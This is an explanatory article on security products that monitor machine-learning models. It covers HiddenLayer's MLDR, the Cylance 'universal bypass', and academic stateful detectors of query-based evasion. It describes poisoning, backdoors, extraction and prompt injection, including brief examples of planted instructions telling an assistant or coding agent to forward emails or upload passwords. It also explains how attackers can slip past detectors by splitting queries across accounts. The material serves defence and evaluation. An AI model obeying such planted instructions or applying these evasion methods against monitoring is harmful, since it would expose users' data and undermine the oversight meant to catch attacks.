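# Machine learning detection and response: products that watch AI models for poisoning, evasion and extraction

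## Attacks on machine-learning models and what it means to detect them

Machine learning detection and response (MLDR) products are security tools that monitor machine-learning models for attacks, alert security staff and offer ways to respond, such as blocking a user. The American company HiddenLayer sold the first product under that name in 2022. By 2026 most vendors called the category AI detection and response (AIDR) and had shifted their focus to language models and agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions with software tools.

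Ordinary security software looks for threats such as malware, stolen passwords and unpatched bugs. An attack on a model may involve none of these. The attacker can hold a valid account and send well-formed requests, because the weakness lies in what the model learned from its data. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and the usual reference for its vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can access.

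### How an attacker reaches a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. To train it, a developer runs an algorithm that goes through many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labeled "spam" or "not spam". The developer then saves the parameters in a file and loads it onto a server, where people or other programs can query the model, which means sending it a new input and getting back its answer.

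An attacker can get in at every stage. Training data often comes from strangers. Developers of large language models scrape it from across the web, and some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The model file is a risk when an organisation uses a model that someone else trained, which is now common. The query interface is the easiest to reach, since an ordinary customer account is usually enough. Language-model applications add another opening, because the model reads web pages, emails and documents while it works, and an attacker may control some of them.

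Which products could detect an attack depends on the route it takes. Software that records queries, for example, has no data on what happened to a training set six months earlier. Scanning a model file doesn't show who queries the model afterwards.

### The main attacks

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to skew the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. The filter kept updating itself on new mail, which let outsiders influence its training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in its accuracy figures. Poisoning that targets a few chosen inputs barely changes those figures and is much harder to notice.

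A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor made by poisoning. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. A backdoored model can behave normally when the trigger is absent, so a standard accuracy test may well miss the backdoor. Attackers can also plant a backdoor by altering the model itself, and some backdoors survive further training by a later user.

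Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate what to change, while one who can only query the model has to search by trial and error. Recent methods for this search typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

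Real attackers often use cruder methods than optimisation algorithms. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. A detector that looks for traces of an optimisation algorithm would have found none in these examples.

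Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. A firm might put a hundred thousand legal questions to a competitor's chatbot and train its own on the replies, and no single question has to look odd. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as recovering details of a model's architecture or parameters. They report that exact recovery is impossible, but a copier can settle for a different model that performs about as well.

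Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. If an assistant reads a user's email, for example, a stranger can send a message telling it to forward certain emails to an outside address, and the assistant may comply. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing in their design reliably separates the two. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form. When the text arrives through a document or web page, the victim is often the model's user.

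### Detection and response

The phrase "detection and response" comes from products that protect endpoints, such as workstations, phones and servers. In a memorandum on federal cybersecurity, the White House (2021) described endpoint detection and response (EDR) as continuous monitoring and data collection on these devices, combined with analysis and rule-based automated responses.

Software on each device generally sends records of activity, called telemetry, to a central system. The Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)*, a set of requirements for certifying such products, describes the same arrangement. Detection rules or statistical models then pick out suspicious records and raise alerts. In a step called triage, an analyst decides whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. If it is real, the analyst works to limit the damage, which is called containment.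 Microsoft's *Overview of endpoint detection and response* describes how the company's own product groups alerts that share a technique or an attacker into one incident and lets analysts isolate a device or quarantine a file.

The steps carry over to models with some changes. Telemetry consists of prompts, outputs, confidence scores, account names and times. Containment might mean refusing a query, suspending an account or returning less detailed answers. Isolating an infected laptop stops it from spreading the infection, but suspending an account that has been copying a model doesn't recover the answers already collected. If a model has been poisoned, there may be nobody to block, and the owner has to repair or retrain it, ideally after tracing the bad examples. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this tracing under the name poison forensics.

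In most large organisations the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that sorts and acts on them. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and applies rules to pick out unusual activity. A SIEM can only detect activity that shows up in the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind spot at the other two. A company that never connects its AI applications to the SIEM has a similar blind spot around its models.

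The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that security teams more often collect too much data than too little, and that too many false alerts can cause "alert fatigue" and lead teams to miss real incidents. Automation only partly solves this. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms carry out containment steps from a prepared playbook, but a badly configured one may treat normal behaviour as an attack and cut off a working service.

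SOC staff also need common names for the attacks they see. For conventional attacks, many use ATT&CK, a public catalogue from MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. ATT&CK lists attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how they achieve it). MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) based ATLAS on observed attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. One of its case studies describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system, with losses of over $77 million.

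ATLAS has grown quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single industry project, and a move to monthly releases. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training body, lists 178 techniques and 68 case studies. The number of techniques is a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because some entries are based only on demonstrations. A newer filter on the ATLAS website helps by separating emerging threats from mature ones. A vendor's use of ATLAS labels also does not prove that its product detects those techniques.

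### Detecting an attack or withstanding it

Another way to deal with attacks is to make the model itself robust, so that they fail whether or not anybody notices. Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences against evasion that have remained effective. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input and takes the model's most likely answer under that noise, which yields a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. Formal verification tries to prove that no small change to an input will alter the answer. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs, smoothing certifies only some inputs, and verification scales badly to large networks.

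Detection doesn't change the model, so a company can add it to a model that it bought and cannot retrain. It can also help against attacks that robustness to evasion doesn't address, such as extraction. A model that resists evasion still gives good answers, which an attacker can use to copy it.

Detecting adversarial examples is hard. Tramèr proved that it is equivalent to classifying them robustly, a result that Vassilev and colleagues list among the basic limits of the field. A vendor that claims near-perfect detection of evasion from single inputs is therefore claiming, in effect, to have solved a problem that researchers have struggled with for over a decade. But the result concerns the input alone, and a monitoring product can also use the sender's identity, earlier queries and timing, which a classifier doesn't normally receive. That extra information is probably the best argument for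 having a separate product.

Many detectors for prompt injection are themselves language models. Vassilev and colleagues caution that these detectors are also vulnerable to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### How to score a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. Vendors like to quote these two, but an analyst with a queue of alerts cares more about precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks:

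precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

A detection rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and designs the attack to get around it. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples this way, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences with attacks tailored to each one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A detection rate from a test without adaptive attacks is best read as an upper limit on the rate to expect against a determined attacker.

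Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If a model receives 1,000,000 queries a day, 100 of them hostile, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate would flag 95 hostile queries and about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%, so an analyst would open more than fifty alerts for each real attack. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 425 hours.

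Even a perfect detection rate would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, or 0.05%, would raise precision to about 16%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

The other option is to judge something larger than a single query. Suppose the same million queries come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and the 100 hostile queries come from 50 of those accounts, two a day from each. The detector stays exactly as it was, but now it raises an alert only when an account collects enough flagged queries. If false alarms fall at random, the numbers come out like this:

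| What the detector judges | When it raises an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One query | The query is flagged | 95 of 100 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| One account over a day | 3 or more flagged queries | About 18 of 50 | About 140 | 11% |
| One account over a week | 12 or more flagged queries | About 50 of 50 | About 3 | 95% |

An honest account sends 700 queries over a week and is wrongly flagged 3.5 times on average, so it rarely reaches 12 flags. A hostile account gets about 17 flags in the same period. One day's traffic is too little to tell the two apart with any confidence.

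The last row makes the detector look better than it would be in practice. Waiting a week gives the attackers 700 answers before anybody acts, which may be tolerable for slow copying but useless against a prompt injection that leaks a file in seconds. False alarms also cluster on certain accounts, because a customer with unusual but legitimate data will set off the detector repeatedly. If 50 of the 9,950 honest accounts were like that, weekly precision would drop to about 50%.

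Attackers can also adapt to the counting. If they spread the same 700 weekly queries over 700 accounts, each account would collect only about one flag more than an honest one, and the weekly rule would probably catch at most one of them. The defender would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

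## HiddenLayer's MLDR, the first product sold under the name

HiddenLayer launched MLDR in July 2022. The founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, had worked together at Cylance, which sold antivirus software built around a machine-learning model. Sestito says in DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* (2022) that an attack on that model led them to start the company. HiddenLayer's *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022) dates the attack to 2019 and describes it as a "universal bypass", a way to make almost any malware look safe. These details match research that the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published in July 2019.

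### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) starts from the product's log files. With detailed logging switched on, the logs showed the model's score for each program, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign. The researchers changed one byte of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, and used the result as their test file. It scored −852, so the product still recognised it as malware.

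The researchers then reverse-engineered the product on their own computer. The model turned each program file into a list of 7,000 numbers, called a feature vector, and multiplied it through three matrices to get a single score. The researchers could call the product's scoring component from a small program of their own, which let them score any file as often as they liked.

Many of the features depended on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program. The product looked up each string in a table, and a match raised or lowered certain features. Strings are easy to tamper with, because adding text to the end of a program file usually doesn't change what the program does. But the table held only hashes, scrambled versions of the strings, so the researchers couldn't tell from it which strings counted in a file's favour.

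The researchers found a clue in another part of the product, a list of a few dozen exceptions that could overrule the main model. One entry contained the name of an online game, which Skylight later revealed to be Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main model to accept the game. They bought a copy, extracted about 5 MB of text from it and appended it to Mimikatz, which raised Mimikatz's score from −852 to 999.

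Later they cut the text down to 60 KB and tried it on 384 malicious files. When they added it several times, the model marked 88.54% of the files as benign. They scored the files with the components they had extracted, but they also ran some altered programs on virtual machines with Cylance installed, and nothing blocked the programs.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, or 50% in Cylance's own tests. At either rate, an attacker with a few malicious programs could expect some to get through. According to SC Media, Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass". Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without telling Cylance first.

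Cylance released a patch within three days. It removed the features easiest to tamper with, and added checks for manipulated files and for features with too much influence on the score. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the enterprise edition, but Skylight couldn't verify this.

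MITRE ATLAS lists the case as an "exercise", its label for demonstrations by researchers, rather than an "incident". The attack steps in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, attribute the bypass to the exceptions that overrode the main model. Skylight's researchers, however, say they considered imitating a program on the exceptions list but gave up because they would have had to match thousands of features. They say they used the list only to guess which strings would raise a file's score from the main model. If Skylight is right, deleting the exceptions would not have fixed the problem, since the main model itself gave the altered files high scores.

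### Whether a traffic monitor would have caught it

A product like MLDR monitors the queries that reach a working model. Skylight's researchers prepared the bypass on their own copy of the model, so Cylance had no queries to monitor.

Cylance could in theory have built a monitor into every installed copy of its product, but the researchers would have bypassed any monitor placed around the normal route to the model because they called the scoring component directly. An attacker can also disconnect the computer from the internet, which prevents any records from reaching the vendor.

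The vendor could not realistically have noticed the attack until an altered file reached a customer's computer. By then the attack was finished, and the monitor would have had only one query to examine. A password stealer with the text of a car-football game attached is an odd file, and its feature vector might have looked odd too. A central service might also have detected the same block of features in unrelated files from many customers. Cylance's patch included a check of roughly this kind. But an attack is harder to detect from a single input than from a series of queries, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting the file until it no longer triggered an alert.

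If Cylance had kept the model on its own servers and let customers' computers send feature vectors to it, every test would have left a record. But the researchers would also have lost access to the exceptions list and the scoring component, so much of the benefit would have come from keeping the model away from them rather than from the records. Once they had picked the right game, they also needed only one query to raise Mimikatz's score from −852 to 999.

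HiddenLayer's first product, MLDR, would probably have missed the preparation for the attack that inspired the company, when stopping the attack would have been most useful. MLDR suits models, such as a bank's fraud model, that attackers can reach only through an interface.

### From a query to an alert

Avendano presents MLDR as an alternative to making models robust. The product consists of a client on the customer's side and a sensor in HiddenLayer's cloud.

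Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. For each payment, the bank's software gives the model a feature vector, which might include the amount, the time and the distance from the cardholder's home, and the model returns a score. The MLDR client, a small piece of software around the model, sends copies of the vector and the score to HiddenLayer. Avendano says installing it can take as little as three lines of code.

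The cloud sensor then looks for signs of an attack using heuristics, which are hand-written rules, and machine-learning detectors. HiddenLayer keeps the details secret, so customers cannot check the rules themselves. Running the detectors in the cloud puts little load on the customer's machines and makes the detectors harder for attackers to study. That protection makes sense after what happened to Cylance, though the same article dismisses "security through obscurity" as a losing battle.

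If the sensor finds something suspicious, it produces an alert in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields. The alert includes the attack's category, a description, an identifier from MITRE ATLAS, and details of when and where it happened. Customers can receive it through HiddenLayer's dashboard, a command-line script, the monitoring service Datadog, or Splunk, a widely used SIEM. After triage, a SOC analyst can pass the alert to the data scientists who run the model.

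By the following year, the alerts carried identifiers for techniques as well as tactics, according to the article *MITRE ATLAS* (Avendano, 2023). The identifiers could save an analyst some reading. One of the article's examples is AML.T0040, access to a model through its query interface. Every paying customer has that access, so this label alone doesn't distinguish an attacker, and the analyst would still need to know what was unusual about the queries.

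DEVOPSdigest repeats a claim that MLDR can analyse "billions of model interactions per minute". At a billion interactions a minute, even a false alarm rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 false alarms a minute across all of HiddenLayer's customers.

### Whether the vectors hide the data

Sending every query to an outside company raises a privacy concern. Avendano answers that HiddenLayer receives only the numerical vectors and can't reconstruct the original inputs from them. This is wrong as a general claim, because whether the inputs can be reconstructed depends on how the customer's model represents its data.

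The claim would be mostly true for Cylance's model. Nobody could rebuild a whole program from the 7,000 features that describe it, although they would reveal a fair amount about it. But many image classifiers take the brightness of each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1, and anyone who knows the scaling and the image's size can turn such a vector back into the picture. In the bank example, the vector may contain the amount and time of the payment in other units.

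Text can also be recovered in many cases. A language model first turns text into token numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word, and anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn them back into text. Embeddings, the vectors a model computes to represent a text's meaning, are harder to reverse because no table maps them back to words. But researchers have trained programs that recover short texts from their embeddings, often word for word, so a customer shouldn't treat embeddings as anonymous either.

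HiddenLayer's own detection ideas also count against the claim. One is to look for batches of nearly identical images. In one of its tests, two images could each differ from the original photo by a single pixel, so the vectors would have to preserve very fine detail for the method to work. A customer could blur or hash the vectors before sending them, but that would leave less information for a detector that compares small changes.

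The service also needs a way to tell users apart. Avendano describes comparing successive inputs from the same requester and blocking that requester if necessary. An account number could serve in place of a name, but the record would still link a person's queries together.

### The responses on offer

Avendano says customers "will be able to" respond to an attack in several ways, but does not show any of them in use. A customer could block a requester or limit how many queries it can send. The product could also alter the scores it returns, redirect the attacker's traffic so staff can study it, or leave the decision to a human.

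A rate limit slows an attack. If an attacker needs 10,000 queries, a limit of 100 a day extends the attack from an afternoon to more than three months, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The limit would also slow honest customers with large jobs.

Altered scores are meant to hinder attackers who learn from small changes in the model's confidence. If a malware score falls from 0.91 to 0.88 after an attacker edits a file, the attacker knows that the edit helped. Random changes to the score hide that signal. They do less against attacks that use only the final decision, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", because a small change in the score may not change the decision. The product could also return false decisions, but then honest customers flagged by mistake would unknowingly get wrong answers.

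Redirecting the traffic has a similar drawback, and a hospital or bank would want to be quite sure of an alert before doing this to a live user. Redirection could still be very useful for studying a patient attacker, who may not notice that the answers now come from somewhere else. Human review seems the safest default for a new product with no published false alarm rate, although it is also the slowest.

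### Four demonstrations, one with alerts

The same article describes four attacks that HiddenLayer carried out with freely available tools. The attacks show fairly convincingly that attacking a model doesn't require much expertise, but they provide much less evidence about detection.

MalwareRL attacks malware classifiers by making a small change to a malicious program, such as adding a section or some text, that leaves the program working. It submits the result to the model and records the score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards, then favours the kinds of changes that lowered the malware score. The tool repeats this until the model classifies the program as clean. HiddenLayer placed the MLDR client around a target model, ran the attack and got "a flurry of alerts" about a possible inference-based attack, its term for attacks that learn from a model's answers.

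Here HiddenLayer did show a detection. The target is also similar to Cylance's model, but the attack is easier to catch than Skylight's because MalwareRL has to send the monitored model one altered file after another. Avendano doesn't say how many queries the attack had made before the first alert, or whether it had already succeeded by then. The article also doesn't mention any ordinary traffic in the test, and without it, a program that raised an alert for every query would have done just as well.

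The One Pixel attack changes a single pixel of an image to make a classifier mislabel it. HiddenLayer used it against a model that labelled photos of faces as male or female. The attack starts with a set of copies, each with one pixel changed at random. It keeps the changes that reduce the model's confidence, combines them into new candidates and tries again. Avendano writes that a monitor could detect the attack by looking for large batches of nearly identical images, but does not report an alert.

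The idea is reasonable. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers. Changing one pixel alters at most three of them, while two unrelated photos would differ in nearly all of them. But some honest users also send near-identical images, such as frames from a security camera, and the detector would need a way to avoid flagging them.

HopSkipJump needs only the model's decisions. Against a fraud model, it could start with an approved transaction and move it step by step towards the fraudulent one the attacker wants to make, while keeping it approved. At each step it searches for the boundary between approved and rejected transactions and estimates which direction to take next. HiddenLayer ran a version of it from Counterfit, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking models, against a credit card fraud model.

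Avendano says that HiddenLayer chose this attack to test whether MLDR could detect it, but gives no result. The article says only that a monitor could measure the distances between successive inputs from the same requester, much as other detectors of similar queries do. A subscription service that charges thousands of customers the same amount would also produce very similar inputs, so a payment company would want to know the false alarm rate before using such a rule.

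KnockoffNets is a model extraction tool that uses reinforcement learning to choose useful inputs. Its creators say that a faithful copy can cost as little as $30. HiddenLayer tried an implementation from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. To detect extraction, Avendano suggests comparing a sequence of queries and answers with the usual traffic, either for that customer or for all customers. Again, the article mentions no alerts. A new customer with an unusual dataset could differ just as much from the usual traffic, which is a general problem for tests that detect extraction.

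| Attack | Target in the demonstration | How MLDR would detect it | Did HiddenLayer report alerts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalwareRL | Malware classifier | Not explained | Yes |
| One Pixel | Classifier of face photos | Large batches of nearly identical images | No |
| HopSkipJump | Credit card fraud model | Small distances between one requester's inputs | No |
| KnockoffNets | Not named | Traffic that differs sharply from the usual | No |

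The article gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for any of the four. HiddenLayer used public tools without modifying them and did not describe an adaptive attack, which might mix in unrelated queries or wait longer between attempts. A better test would run each attack many times within a realistic stream of legitimate queries, and count the alerts and the queries made before the first alert.

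### From classifiers to agents

SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022) reported in October that HiddenLayer had raised $6 million and was selling MLDR together with two other tools. One scanned model files for malicious code, and the other reported on the security of a company's models. HiddenLayer was still looking for "design partners", early customers who would help shape the product.

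HiddenLayer raised another $50 million in September 2023, with Microsoft's venture fund as one of the two lead investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023). In March 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced AI Detection & Response for Generative AI and described its platform as "formerly known as MLDR". The new product intercepts traffic to and from language-model applications and can block it or alert the security team.

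This meant the software had to read the text of prompts, for example to find and remove a password, whereas a detector of repeated queries can work with numbers alone. The 2024 announcement still says that HiddenLayer "does not require access to raw data and algorithms". That is hard to reconcile with intercepting prompts and replies, unless "access" means only that the text stays on the customer's own systems.

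HiddenLayer makes broader claims for the renamed product in an undated datasheet. It says the product observes only vectorized inputs and protects against prompt injection, leaks of personal information, evasion, extraction and data poisoning, covering more than 64 attack tactics and techniques. The datasheet describes poisoning as changing a model through its inputs or feedback. A monitor might catch that if the model keeps learning from its users, but not if the attacker altered the training data before the model went into use.

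By 2026, most of the company's new features concerned agents. In March, HiddenLayer (2026) announced tools for following what agents do, investigating their past activity and stopping unsafe actions. In August, it added Agent Harness Security for coding agents, which write and run software on developers' machines. Agent Harness Security monitors prompts, commands, file edits and tool results by connecting to the points where a coding agent lets outside software inspect its work.

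A coding agent might open a project's instructions and find a hidden instruction to upload the company's passwords. HiddenLayer's software could block the upload, remove the passwords before the model receives them, or add text that steers the agent back to its task. HiddenLayer prefers the last two options where a block would halt a long automated job. Some coding agents give outside software less control than others, and the product reports which protections are active for each one. This is useful to buyers because an alert about a dangerous command is much less valuable if the software could not stop it.

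HiddenLayer's sales material still mentions the older attacks. Its June 2026 announcement of an integration with the data company Databricks lists model theft and "adversarial ML techniques" among the threats it can identify, now alongside prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. The announcement doesn't explain how the detection works.

In September, HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million in new funding, more than 50 new customers over the past year and a more than tenfold rise in annual recurring revenue. At the end of November, HiddenLayer (2026) added more security and governance features for companies' agents. Customers evidently want such products, but their spending is weak evidence that the detectors work. A company that buys a monitor and gets no alerts can't easily tell whether it had no attacks or the monitor missed them.

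HiddenLayer's partnerships don't show whether its product works either. The company is one of more than 20 industry partners in Prometheus, a US Department of Energy initiative on AI for nuclear power, which the department selected to receive $60 million over three years. HiddenLayer's announcement says the company is contributing expertise and doesn't mention a government test of its product. HiddenLayer is also a founding member of a partner programme run by the software company ServiceNow, which says that products must pass qualification and integration testing before it lists them. The announcement doesn't say that this testing includes attacks on models.

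HiddenLayer says it has 39 granted patents and 65 pending. These might reveal more about its methods, because a patent has to describe an invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, but it doesn't have to show how many attacks the invention catches. The 2022 articles, the datasheet and the funding announcement give no detection rate, false alarm rate or independent test result. The best public evidence for the original MLDR is therefore still the MalwareRL demonstration, which HiddenLayer ran itself.

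## Detecting evasion from runs of similar queries

HiddenLayer suggested catching evasion by looking for batches of nearly identical inputs, but published no results. Academic researchers have tested the idea in detail, mostly on image classifiers. They call it stateful detection, because the detector keeps a record of past queries (its state) and compares each new query with that record.

### Why an attacker's queries look alike

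Suppose an attacker wants a service to label a photo of a dog as a cat, while the photo still looks like the same dog to a person. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate the gradient, which is how the "cat" score responds to a small change in each number. Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient. One way is to query the model with many copies of the photo, each with different random noise lightly added. Noise that raises the "cat" score points roughly in a useful direction, and averaging over many copies improves the estimate. The attacker then changes the photo slightly in that direction and starts again.

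The attacker has to try images that are close to one another, because the estimate only holds near the photo where the attacker made it. If the service returns a label without a score, most small changes leave the label the same, so the attacker usually needs more queries. Some attacks, including the HopSkipJump attack that HiddenLayer tried, start from a real photo of a cat and work towards the original photo of the dog. They also produce long runs of similar images, since the finished image has to look almost exactly like the dog photo.

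*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that the HopSkipJump attack uses about 96% of its queries to estimate gradients. The images in these queries are very close together. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than random pairs of ordinary photos.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

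*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind. The detector stores each account's queries for a limited time. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored images most similar to it and averages the distances to them. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the service closes the account.

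Chen and colleagues trained a neural network, called an encoder, to summarise each image in 256 numbers, so that images that look alike to a person get similar summaries. An attacker could easily defeat a direct comparison of pixels, because shifting a photo sideways by a pixel or two changes many of its pixel values. The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

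The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes. The NES attack, which estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which takes small steps along the border between two labels, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off one detection about every 51 queries, which is about the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

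Both attacks still succeeded every time, because a new account starts with an empty history. The defence works by forcing the attacker to open many accounts. Opening 288 accounts to alter one image is a serious obstacle if each needs its own credit card, but much less of one if a script can create them for free. Chen and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that disguised each query. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and needed about 97 accounts.

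Google's image service at the time allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so one user could send at most 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing summaries of those queries would take 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month. An attacker who stayed on one account and waited for old queries to expire would need over a year to attack a single image.

### Counting shared hashes

Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier queries from all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. This requires a faster method than pixel-by-pixel comparison, which took 23 minutes on their server to check one large photo against a million earlier ones.

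Blacklight first rounds every pixel value to a coarse level (quantisation), which removes most tiny changes. It then writes the image as one long row of numbers and cuts the row into overlapping segments. A hash function turns each segment into a number that looks random. Identical segments always give the same hash, but changing even one value in a segment produces an unrelated hash. The more hashes two images share, the more alike they are.

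For example, a made-up image has 12 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Each level spans 50 brightness values, and each segment covers four pixels, which gives nine overlapping segments.

| Image | Pixel values | Levels after rounding | Hashes shared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12, 30, 98, 75, 110, 130, 160, 170, 210, 220, 90, 40 | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 1 0 | 9 of 9 |
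| Altered copy | 15, 27, 101, 78, 107, 133, 157, 173, 213, 217, 93, 37 | 0 0 2 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 1 0 | 6 of 9 |
| Unrelated image | 205, 180, 22, 140, 66, 240, 15, 95, 120, 33, 175, 60 | 4 3 0 2 1 4 0 1 2 0 3 1 | 0 of 9 |

The attacker has changed every pixel of the copy by 3. Rounding removes eleven of the changes. The third pixel goes from 98 to 101, which moves it up a level and changes the three segments that contain it. The other six segments still match. A rule that flags any image sharing more than half its hashes with an earlier one would catch the copy but not the unrelated image.

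A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 segments of 20 values each. Blacklight hashes each segment and keeps only 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint, choosing them by numerical order so that the same image always gets the same fingerprint. If one value changes level, at most 20 segments change, and the fingerprint usually stays exactly the same. Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 hashes with any single earlier query. It also mixes a secret random value into the hashing, so attackers can't calculate the fingerprints themselves.

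Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, it detected four of the attacks after 2 to 7 queries and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

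A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit in 2 GB. Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds, and the time hardly increased as the database grew. The service can clear the database every day to save space. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed after the next clearing would still need about three years to finish even the fastest of the five attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested the older detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. The low share follows from the detector's design, since one detection every 51 queries is just under 2%. Chen and colleagues assumed that losing an account would hurt the attacker. Li and colleagues assumed that it wouldn't, which seems safer for a service with free accounts.

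### Harmless queries that look alike

Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a service with a million queries a day would refuse about 1,000 legitimate ones. The real number could be much higher, because the test datasets consist mostly of unrelated photos. A customer whose upload times out will probably send the same photo again, and Blacklight would flag the second copy because all 50 hashes match.

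Security cameras are an even harder case. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 camera stills each. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. It also flagged 18 of 100 sequences of unrelated ImageNet photos. After the researchers tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, these false alarms disappeared, but it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, had already analysed the trade-off between detection and false alarms mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rate.

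Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a second check. After finding a run of similar queries, it examines the model's scores in the order they came. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to shift steadily over the run. The researchers expect the scores for harmless stills to go up and down at random. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to measure whether each score depends on the ones before it.

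This detector caught all 100 attack sequences on both datasets and raised no false alarms on the camera stills. It reacted more slowly than Blacklight, after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It needed about 25 MB of memory and at most 5 milliseconds per query.

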